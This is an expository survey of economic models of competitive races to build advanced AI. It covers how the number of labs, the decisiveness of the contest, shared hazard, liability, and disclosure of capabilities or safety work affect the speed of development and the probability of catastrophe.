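Research shares vary much more than arrival dates. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and quadrupling the resources devoted to research only doubles its pace. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent therefore delays arrival by only about four months. Labs can devote at most 95 per cent to research because safety takes the other 5, so adding a fifth lab to four would change neither the research share nor the risk.

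The hurdle also depends on more than the number of labs. With three labs, making the contest half as decisive reduces research to 8 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent, slightly larger reductions than removing a lab would bring. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has almost the same effect. By the same formula, two labs in a contest twice as decisive would face a hurdle of 9.5 per cent, higher than three labs face in the original contest. A merger would therefore not slow the race if it left two evenly matched labs competing for customers who rarely switch.

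Gan also separates the contest from the hazard externality by removing each in turn. If a lottery decides who wins the prize, three labs put 0.33 per cent of their computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the harm its own hazard does to the industry, the share for research falls to 3.1 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 33 per cent. Under a common rule, which removes both, the probability is 6 per cent.

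Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if it is done second. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm from its speed will respond three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The model therefore doesn't support attributing most of the risk to commercial competition, although the 91 per cent figure seems to imply it.

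### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk from AI. Four of the main inputs are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example has three companies, a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, which falls to 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power.

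Gan also set κ, the decisiveness of the contest, without market data, choosing the value at which three labs would put exactly 50 per cent of their computing power into research. The 50 and 75 per cent in the three-lab row are therefore inputs, and only the rows for two and four labs are predictions. This value of κ implies that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by about 2.5. Evidence from AI markets for a similar figure would strengthen the case for the numbers.

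When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 per cent research an equilibrium. With an 18-month takeoff, a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 per cent through safety learning and adds back 2.6 per cent through longer exposure. A nine-month takeoff concentrates the same danger in half the time, so longer exposure adds back 6.4 per cent, while the reduction from learning barely changes. The value of a month's delay then peaks at 16 per cent research and falls beyond it. A lab whose rivals were at 50 per cent would do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by going as fast as possible.

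The 13-month limit falls within the range of the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period, which Gan reports as 9 to 18 months. But the failure doesn't mean that labs would stop racing. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put the maximum 95 per cent into research.

The calibration also fails if delay reduces the danger too little. This happens if a 12-month pause leaves the probability of catastrophe above about 49 per cent, instead of cutting it to 40 per cent. It also happens if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from using powerful systems rather than training stronger ones, because a slower lab spends longer exposed to the systems it already has.

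The last failure occurs when the risk is low. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even if the prize were a lottery. At a probability of 10 per cent, the value of a month is only 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent that discounting and the hazard externality together require. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, which would put many of them in this range. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, so its probability should be higher than a general estimate, and uses 25 per cent as a cautious lower case. At 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule when Gan averages the two orders of removal, down from 65 per cent in the main scenario.

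In Gan's model, better safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe less than one might hope, because the labs respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the three labs kept their original pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the probability falls only to 66 per cent.

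### Who enters the race

Both of these models take the number of developers as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, derive it from the costs of competing. Theirs is an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its effort but only the winner receives the prize. If a team invests x and all the teams together invest X, its chance of winning is:

ax/(b + X).

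Here *a* is the best chance the team's technology allows, and *b* is the difficulty of the research, which can keep even a team with no rivals from reaching *a*. Each unit of investment costs *c*, and the prize is worth 1. Teams want the highest chance of winning they can get without expecting to lose money.

A team that invests x expects a profit of ax/(b + X) − cx, where X is the total investment of all teams. The team at least breaks even as long as X is no greater than a/c − b, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. Each team is willing to invest until the total reaches its own coefficient, so the team with the highest coefficient pushes the total beyond the point where any other team could break even, and only that team enters. Teams that tie for the highest coefficient can all enter, but together they invest as much as one of them would have alone.

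In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams choose how much to invest, not how carefully to work. Competition can still remove the safer team if careful work costs more. Suppose two teams both have a = 0.6 and b = 1. A unit of investment costs the careless team 0.10 and the careful team 0.12, because the careful team also pays for safety work. The formula gives the careless team a coefficient of 5 and the careful team a coefficient of 4, so the careless team invests 5, succeeds half the time, and keeps the careful team out.

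Naudé and Dimitri show that a leader that puts maximising profit ahead of winning invests less, which can leave room for a weaker team to enter. In the example, the careless team would invest only 0.83 and have a 10 per cent chance of success, while the careful team would invest 3.17 and have a 38 per cent chance. There would be two developers instead of one, but total investment would fall from 5 to 4 and the careful team would be more likely to win.

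Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious competitors would never be very large, because AGI is difficult to build and competing is expensive. They put the number at about half a dozen in 2018, and noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Eight years later, according to Gan, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Google is the only one of the three patent leaders that signed. The signatories include a chip maker and no Chinese company, so they aren't a count of frontier labs, but the list suggests that the field has stayed small while its membership has changed.

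Public policy can also change who enters. Naudé and Dimitri consider a second prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. This prize raises the coefficients and leads teams to invest more, but their paper is inconsistent about its effect on the number of teams. They predict more competitors in one passage and possibly fewer in another. They also propose taxing the winner at a rate that depends on how dangerous its AGI is. In the example, a 50 per cent tax on the careless team alone would lower its coefficient from 5 to 2, and only the careful team would enter. This would work only if a government could judge how dangerous an AGI was and the teams believed beforehand that it could collect the tax from whoever had built one.

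## When do additional rivals make developers more careful?

A new rival can make the others more careful if each developer stays fully exposed to the danger it creates. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, Polborn (2025) models a race in which one reckless developer can bring disaster on everyone, and finds that two competitors can be more dangerous than three or ten. Polborn later co-wrote the model in which firms split a fixed pool of resources and extra firms make the race more dangerous. The two results differ because the models make different assumptions.

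### The most reckless developer sets the risk

Polborn starts with the Manhattan Project, where physicists in 1942 feared that a hot enough atomic explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nobody knew how large a bomb that would take, or whether any bomb could do it. But if one bomb of a given size is safe, a second of the same size is safe too, so the danger depends only on the largest bomb that anyone explodes.

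In the model, N developers each choose a level of recklessness, x, such as how much an AI system may do on its own. A disaster happens if the highest x passes a threshold whose position nobody knows. If there is no disaster, the developers compete for a prize in a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Developer i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how decisive the contest is. At α = 1, a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total strength.

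The winner gets π, a developer that loses but survives gets 0, and a disaster gives everyone −1. Here π is the size of the prize relative to how much worse a disaster is than losing but surviving. In the formulas from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, π was the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity would be π/(1 + π), so a π of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

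All the developers end up equally reckless. A developer whose x is below the highest can raise it to that level without adding danger, because the most reckless developer already sets the risk. Doing so improves its chance of winning, so it catches up. No developer wants to drop below the others either, since that would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

The developer that values winning most determines how fast all the developers go. It gains the most from going a little faster, so it still wants to speed up when the others no longer do. Once it speeds up, they follow, even if they would have preferred everyone to be more careful.

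### Why two can be the worst number

Suppose all N developers have chosen the same x, and the one that values winning most considers raising its own by 1 per cent. Its gain and loss are as follows:

- Its chance of winning, now 1/N, rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Winning is worth π.
- The chance of avoiding a disaster falls by ε per cent. Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. A disaster costs the developer 1 + π/N, because it loses its survival and a 1-in-N chance of the prize.

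Both effects are proportional to the current chance of avoiding a disaster, which therefore cancels. In the most careful equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

α(N − 1)π/N² = ε(1 + π/N), which gives ε = α × (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)).

The fraction (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)) measures the pressure to speed up. More rivals reduce the gain from recklessness, because a small increase in x is less likely to beat all of them. At α = 1, a 1 per cent increase in x adds 0.25 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning in a two-way race, but only 0.16 points in a five-way race.

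The loss shrinks much less if the prize is small. At π = 0.5, a developer loses 1.25 in a disaster if it has one rival and 1.1 if it has four. Most of that loss is its own destruction, which is just as bad for it however many others are destroyed too. In an ordinary externality problem, by contrast, each member of a bigger group bears a smaller part of the harm it causes.

Polborn proves that two developers are the worst case if π is at most 1. At π = 1, a developer would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a disaster. Polborn expects almost anyone to refuse that coin toss, which is plausible if the disaster is human extinction. But a company that sees a disaster only as the end of its business could easily have a π above 1.

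The result also assumes that newcomers care no more about winning than the existing developers. Suppose the risk of disaster is proportional to x and α = 1. Two developers with a π of 0.1 then accept a risk of 2.3 per cent. A third developer with the same π would lower the risk to 2.1 per cent, but a third with a π of 0.5 would raise it to 8.7 per cent. If new entrants vary in how much they want to win, a larger field is more likely to include a very eager one.

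Decisiveness (α) can matter far more than the number of developers. With two developers and a π of 0.1, raising α from 3 to 30 increases the risk from 6.7 to 42 per cent. For any positive π, a high enough α makes maximum recklessness the only equilibrium, even if every developer fears a disaster much more than it wants the prize.

In a very decisive contest, extra rivals also reduce risk less than the formula implies, because the derivation covers only small increases in x. With five developers, a π of 0.1 and an α of 30, the formula gives a risk of 32 per cent. But at that level, one developer could increase its x by 6 per cent, raise its chance of winning from 20 to 59 per cent, and be better off. If increases of any size are allowed, the most careful equilibrium has a risk of about 38 per cent, which is still below the 42 per cent for two developers.

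Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because if every other developer is fully reckless, one that holds back only falls behind. Following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, Polborn expects players to settle on the best available equilibrium, and notes that they would do so if they moved in turn. The model doesn't show that they would reach it when moving at the same time, and a larger group might find it harder.

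### When each lab adds its own risk

The same pressure appears in a variant of Gan's model in which a new lab adds hazard instead of taking over a share of the existing total. Each lab produces a fixed amount at any given pace, equal to a third of the hazard of the original three-lab industry. The value of a month's delay at which labs stop slowing down becomes:

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB).

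A surviving loser in this model keeps a business worth B, so π in Polborn's sense is Π/B. Dividing the last fraction by B gives

V = 3r + 3κ × (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)),

which contains exactly the fraction from Polborn's model. Neither paper draws this comparison, but it follows from their equations.

To find the worst number of developers, treat N as continuous and set the derivative of the fraction to zero. This gives N² − 2N − π = 0, so the pressure peaks at

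N = 1 + √(1 + π).

Since N has to be a whole number, the worst case is two developers when the prize π is below 1, three when it is between 1 and 5, and four when it is between 5 and 11. These ranges agree with Polborn's limit of 1 and with Gan's finding that the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs when the prize is three times the value of a lab's business.

The table gives the pressure for two prizes. It also shows the risk of disaster in Polborn's model when α = 1 and danger is proportional to x, first with a shared threshold and then with a separate risk from each developer.

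| Prize (π) | Developers | Pressure to speed up | Risk if only the most reckless matters | Risk if each adds its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.100 | 9.1% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.095 | 8.7% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.073 | 6.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.300 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.300 | 23% | 73% |

Each developer makes the same choice in both risk columns, because a small increase in its own x endangers it equally in either case. At a π of 0.5, each developer runs a 9.1 per cent risk when there are two and a 6.8 per cent risk when there are five. But if those risks are separate, the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster rises from 17 to 30 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' model can give the opposite result, in which adding teams lowers the total risk even though each risk-taking team becomes less careful.

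Total risk can rise in Gan's variant for the same reason. With Gan's values for the discount rate and decisiveness, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 per cent for three and 7.5 per cent for five, so each of five labs races a little less hard than each of three. But total hazard would stay level only if each of the five produced 40 per cent less hazard than each of the three, and the hurdle falls too little for that. Gan finds that total risk rises with every lab added from one to five. This is a numerical result, and other values could give a different one.

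### When a rival's release serves as a test

Rivals can also make a firm more careful by giving it a reason to wait and watch. *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), studies two firms deciding when to release an AI product. It compares the firms' decisions when they compete with their decisions when they coordinate to maximise joint profit. The model never adds a third firm, so it covers only the effect of having a competitor at all.

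The model has two periods, and each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a lone seller 1 per period. The seller of an unsafe product pays L in liability and then withdraws it, which prevents further harm. A firm that releases in the first period learns immediately whether its product is safe. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which detects an unsafe product with probability β and never rejects a safe one.

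Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. If one releases first and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of more than half after the other releases. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to user data, customers' switching costs and the use of better models to build the next ones. The last parameter, ρ, measures the extent to which the two products share flaws. When ρ is 0, the safety of each product is independent of the other's, and when ρ is 1, the products are either both safe or both unsafe. Firms that build on similar foundation models would have a higher ρ.

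Both examples in the table assume fully shared flaws, equal weight on the two periods and a liability of 1. In the early-release example, λ is 55 per cent, the test is perfect and the first mover keeps 75 per cent of the market. In the waiting example, λ is 60 per cent, the test detects 75 per cent of unsafe products and the first mover keeps 60 per cent.

| First-period choices | Early-release example | Waiting example |
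|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.225 each | 0.069 each |
| One releases, one waits | 0.238 and 0.113 | 0.04 and 0.16 |
| Both release | 0.175 each | 0.10 each |

In the early-release example, each firm does better by releasing early, regardless of what the other does, although both would earn more by waiting for the test. This race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma. In the waiting example, each firm does better by waiting, although they would earn more if both released. Neither goes first, because a firm that waits can learn from its rival's success or failure whether its own product is safe, and avoid the loss if it isn't.

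Choi and colleagues find that as λ rises, competition can first lead to races to the bottom, then to too little early release, and finally makes no difference compared with coordination. With a liability of 1, equal weight on both periods and a k of 75 per cent, races are possible when λ is between 50 and 60 per cent, and too little early release is possible between 60 and about 73 per cent. Above that, neither firm would release early, whether they competed or coordinated.

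If the chance that the product is unsafe is below 50 per cent, both firms release immediately whether or not they compete, because each expects a profit even in the first period. The cutoff is 1/(1 + L), where L is the seller's liability for an unsafe product as a multiple of one period's profit. If L were 9, the cutoff would be 10 per cent, so races could occur with much safer technologies.

A larger first-mover advantage makes races more likely. It raises each firm's reward for releasing first but does not change which decision is best for the two firms together, because one firm's extra share comes from the other.

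Shared flaws also make races more likely. If a firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm expects to face competition and a head start is more valuable to it. In the early-release example, reducing ρ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the value of the head start from 0.11 to 0.08. A firm then does best to wait if its rival waits, but still does best to release if its rival releases. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which both firms can still release early because each fears that the other will. The predicted ranges for λ assume that the firms reach the better equilibrium, which excludes races of this kind, so the full range for races is wider.

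For riskier technologies, shared flaws usually strengthen the incentive to wait, because a rival's release reveals more about a firm's own product. Competition tends to distort decisions most when tests are of middling quality. With poor tests, waiting teaches the firms little and releasing early may be best for both, while with very good tests, each firm may want to wait anyway. However, a large enough first-mover advantage can cause a race even with perfect tests.

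The firms' best joint decision may still be bad for the public. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally, neither firm should release early. In that case, competition that leads both to wait benefits the public, even though it reduces their joint profit. A single firm's incentives match the public's when liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe product and C is consumers' benefit from a safe one, relative to the firm's profit. If D is 30 and C is 2, liability should be 10.

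Waiting for a rival to fail makes sense only if the failure mostly hurts the rival. Suppose that in the waiting example a failed release cost each firm 0.5, whichever firm had released the product, so that their combined loss was still 1. If its rival waits, a firm would get 0.34 from releasing and 0.07 from waiting. If its rival releases, the firm would get 0.10 from releasing and −0.14 from waiting. Both firms would therefore release early. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a harmful product in time, so it fits faulty commercial software much better than an AI system that escapes human control.

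### Competing to sell the safer product

Firms may also compete on safety itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a preprint, analyzes a market in which one AI provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The competitors are the provider's customers, not rival labs. Each business bears the fines or reputational damage from its own accidents, and can reduce the number of accidents by adding safety training to the provider's model.

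A business that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competing businesses therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Each business counts the sales it takes from rivals as a gain, but these gains and losses cancel out across the industry. In a race for a prize, the same wish to take business from rivals pushes competitors to move faster.

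Adding more businesses still lowers how much safety each one pays for. Each sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents. Suppose the products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the accidents that more data could prevent. By Tsoy's formulas, with two businesses, each chooses 15 per cent more safety data than would maximise industry profit. With five, each chooses 53 per cent more than would maximise industry profit, but 17 per cent less than each business chooses when there are two.

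Product similarity also affects safety investment. With two businesses, greater similarity lowers investment until the products are about two-thirds of the way to identical, then raises it. At first, competition mainly reduces sales and profits, but eventually the chance to take a rival's customers matters more.

The provider's incentives are different because its safety work benefits every customer. The more businesses use the model, the more the provider can earn by making it safer, since each will pay more for fewer accidents. With enough customers, the provider can do so much safety training that the businesses do none of their own. The safety of the final products therefore falls as the first few businesses join and can rise again once there are many. The provider may still do less than would be best for the industry, because bargaining over fees gives it only part of the value it creates.

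In an appendix, Tsoy considers several competing providers, which is closer to a race between frontier labs. In this model, if customers find it costly to switch, adding a provider lowers fees but doesn't change how much its rivals invest in safety.

Several assumptions in Tsoy's model favour safety. It leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. Safety work costs money but does not delay a developer, so there is no trade-off between safety and speed, which is central to race models. The businesses also have to bear the cost of accidents. If a chatbot helped someone attack a third party and neither its seller nor the seller's customers paid for the damage, competition would give the seller no reason to prevent the attack.

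### Which assumptions decide the answer

In Polborn's model, extra rivals can make developers more careful because each developer is still responsible for the full effect of its own speed. In Gan's main model, each developer's share of the hazard shrinks as others join, so the pressure to speed up keeps rising. A new developer's effect on its rivals' caution therefore depends on whether it adds danger of its own or takes over part of the danger they were already causing.

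If an additional lab adds danger of its own, total risk depends on whether the labs would fail independently. Labs that use the same methods might all lose control at the same level of capability, as in Polborn's model, where they share a threshold. A second lab at that level would then add little risk. But if one lab might make a mistake in training and another might have its model stolen, each adds a separate chance of disaster, and total risk can rise even as every lab becomes more careful. Shared flaws therefore limit total risk in Polborn's model, but they encourage early release in the model of Choi and colleagues.

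Developers compete on safety only if customers notice the harm or sellers have to pay for it. Both are more likely when the harm comes from unreliable advice or a faulty product than from a rare disaster that mostly hurts people who aren't customers. A new lab could therefore push its rivals to make more reliable chatbots while also making a catastrophe more likely.

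## Is the race more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities?

A developer's caution depends partly on where it thinks its rivals stand. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once each team knows its own capability, learning its rival's can make the race either safer or more dangerous. The model therefore only partly supports their conclusion that the danger grows the more teams know about capabilities, including their own.

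### Ignorance, private knowledge and public knowledge

The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the 2013 formulas. As before, e is enmity and μ is the highest possible capability.

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 0.5 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 83% | 78% |
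| All capabilities | 42% | 23% | 83% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because their scores are then further apart. They all choose the same safety level, so their scores differ by as much as their capabilities do. A team that knows it is strong gives up some of its advantage to be safer, which brings its score closer to those of weaker teams. At e = 1, this halves the distance between the two teams' scores and makes a small cut in safety twice as likely to change the winner.

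Now suppose each team knows its own capability and then learns its rival's. Before the disclosure, a leader with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). Afterwards, it chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. The safety level is capped at 1 in both cases.

At e = 1, a leader with a capability of 1.9 chooses a safety level of 0.95 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it learns that the rival has 1.7, it lowers its safety level to 0.2. A leader with 1.3 starts at 0.65, but if it learns that its rival has only 0.3, it can choose complete safety.

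Disclosure makes the winner safer if the weaker team's capability is less than 1/(1 + e) of the stronger team's, unless the winner was already completely safe. In the first column of the table, that happens in half of all races, but the losses in the other half are larger, because extending a lead beyond 1 can't make the leader any safer. When μ is 1 or less, no lead exceeds 1. The gains and losses then cancel exactly at e = 1, so private and public knowledge both give 83 per cent in the third column.

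Lower enmity favours disclosure. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles Δ/e but raises x/(1 + e) by only a third. In the last column, disclosure makes two-thirds of races safer, and the winner's average safety rises from 0.22 to 0.33.

Secrecy becomes safer relative to openness as μ rises. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if all the teams are weak, while with public knowledge it does so whenever a rival is close behind. As μ rises, the chance that all N teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ^N, but the chance of a close second falls only in proportion to 1/μ. At e = 0.5, two teams are safer with public knowledge if μ is below about 1.67 and with private knowledge if it is above that.

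When μ is high, having more teams also strengthens the case for secrecy. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, disclosure roughly triples the risk with two teams and multiplies it by 17 with five.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when μ and e are low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain restraint.

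### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the peer-reviewed *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the 2013 model's assumption that the higher score always wins. They model a race between two states rather than several companies. If one state's score is d higher than the other's, its odds of winning are exp(m × d) to 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race. Each state has an even chance of winning when m = 0, and the model approaches the 2013 one as m grows without limit.

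Under their payoffs, when rivals know each other's capabilities, two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses e = 1 and compares equally capable rivals with rivals whose capabilities differ by 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Winner's average safety, level rivals | Winner's average safety, rivals 1 apart |
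|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.86 |

When states disclose their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Greater decisiveness makes this second effect much worse. As decisiveness rises from m = 2 to m = 20, the safety of a race between level rivals falls by 90%, while a race with a wide gap stays almost as safe.

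Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. At e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous at about m = 6, where a score 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. As the race becomes less decisive, risk falls in both cases, but more slowly under private knowledge. When states know each other's capabilities, they end up with nearly equal scores, so adding a little luck makes a small cut in safety much less useful. Under private knowledge, their scores usually end up some way apart, and a little more luck barely changes a state's chance of winning or its reasons for caution.

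The extra danger from disclosure can also disappear again when a race leaves nothing to chance. For the same e and μ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 per cent in such a race, whether knowledge is private or public. At those values, disclosure increases the risk in races that are highly decisive but still leave something to chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, rivals should disclose their capabilities early and keep them private in the final stages. But in the researchers' model, decisiveness stays fixed throughout a race and both states know it. In practice, each developer would have to judge it. The researchers also warn that hype about fast and certain progress could itself raise the risk by convincing rivals that cutting precautions would benefit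 them.

They illustrate rising decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and its spending on capability rose sharply relative to its spending on safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have encouraged haste and secrecy anyway.

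### What happened when rivals guessed wrong

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the race to build intercontinental ballistic missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure of the Soviet Union's real capability might have prevented a dangerous build-up.

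The dates only partly support this. The United States learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Fear of a Soviet lead can't explain that later growth, which was far larger than the growth before 1961.

The case also doesn't match the model's private-knowledge condition very well. In the model, each state doesn't know its rival's capability but knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is. The United States was badly wrong about the likely size of the Soviet arsenal. Secrecy can therefore do harm that the model leaves out, by letting a developer exaggerate its progress or its rivals imagine the worst.

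The space race is their example of public knowledge between close rivals. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then pushed the delayed American programme forward. An American satellite launch failed that December, and the first success came in January 1958. The case shows that a public demonstration can make a rival hurry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because neither a launch date nor a count of missiles measures how many precautions a state dropped.

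### When the loser's system can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the basic model so that the loser's precautions also count. Overall safety becomes a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety level and 1 − γ on the loser's. In the basic model γ is 1, so only the winner's safety level counts. When γ is 0.5, both count equally.

If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the extension multiplies each state's safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), provided that level was originally below 1. At e = 1 and γ = 0.5, safety falls by half, because a state's precautions do half as much to make its own victory safe, and it puts no value on making its rival's victory safe. The same multiplier applies to two evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities, so disclosure doesn't remove the problem.

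With private knowledge and enmity below 1, the weakest states become more careful, because they expect to lose and their precautions still affect whether the winner's success is safe. Moderately strong states then take the most risk, and since they are more likely to win than the weakest states, the overall danger increases.

### How capable the follower is

In the models above, a longer known lead makes the leader safer. That may not hold if a follower can deploy a risky technology before anyone understands it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models a race in which states can deploy such a technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. When enmity between the states is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower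 is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

An example shows why. Suppose a follower that waits is certain to see the leader win safely, an outcome worth 1 − e to the follower. If the follower deploys now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, its attempt fails harmlessly and the leader wins. As in the 2013 model, winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0.

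At e = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.4 and deploying is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the follower deploys. At e = 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 and deploying only 0.61, so it waits. A much weaker follower would wait even at e = 0.6. If it had a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of failing harmlessly, deploying would be worth only 0.34.

Suppose catching up would let the follower make the same attempt with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and nothing else changed. At e = 0.6, the danger from its deployment would fall from 30 to 5 per cent. At e = 0.3, the danger would rise from zero to 5 per cent, because the follower would no longer wait.

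Learning that two rivals are far apart is therefore reassuring only if the follower gives up. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume a single contest in which a state can gain ground only by dropping precautions, which gives a distant follower little chance. A follower with a usable but poorly understood system could instead use it as it is, and a government or company that hates losing may do so.

### Knowing how careful a rival is

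Calls for transparency often concern safety work rather than capability. In both the 2013 model and the Emery-Xu and colleagues model, teams choose their safety levels at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. In equilibrium, each team correctly predicts the others' choices, so it would learn nothing new if they were disclosed. Disclosure could matter for real developers, who may be wrong about their rivals or may be able to prove what they will do before the others decide.

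In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with public capabilities, two equally capable rivals each choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium when e = 1 and m = 4. Under the model's payoffs, a team would do best at about 0.32 if it knew its rival would take no precautions, and at about 0.80 if it knew its rival would take every precaution, because it could then be much safer and still be the likely winner.

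A team can also benefit from being seen to be careful. If one team chose complete safety in secret while its rival stayed at 0.5, the careful team would win only 12 per cent of the time. If it could prove its choice in advance, the rival would move to 0.80 and the careful team would win 31 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff would be 0.31, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary equilibrium. A promise that nobody can check does not have this effect, because the rival has no reason to change its plans.

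The effect reverses when a rival cares less about disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be true of autocracies, and find that a democracy would take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Evidence that a rival is careless could therefore make both sides less safe.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers a requirement that labs spend more of their computing power on safety. Monitoring could enforce this, but each lab would still be rewarded for speed. If all three labs in his model raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their pace.

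Gan applies this to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed and doesn't require the companies to publish audit results. In Gan's model, the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work but wouldn't slow the race. The model can't predict how well the audits would find problems.

### When rivals share their research

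Receiving a rival's research changes the race because a lab can use the findings to improve its own system. Gan studies an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. The labs then all build on the same findings, so none can get ahead.

With three labs, extra research by one brings all three to the finish earlier, so that lab's chance of winning the prize stays at one in three. Because the lab does a third of the total work, its increase adds a third as much speed and a third as much danger as the same increase by all three labs would. The lab therefore weighs a third of the benefit of speed against a third of the harm. This leads to the same choice as weighing the full benefit against the full harm, as a common rule does.

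Publication therefore removes both the contest and the hazard externality, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent, the same as under a common rule. In the main scenario, the average share of computing power used for capability research falls from 50 to 0.06 per cent, and the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 69 months.

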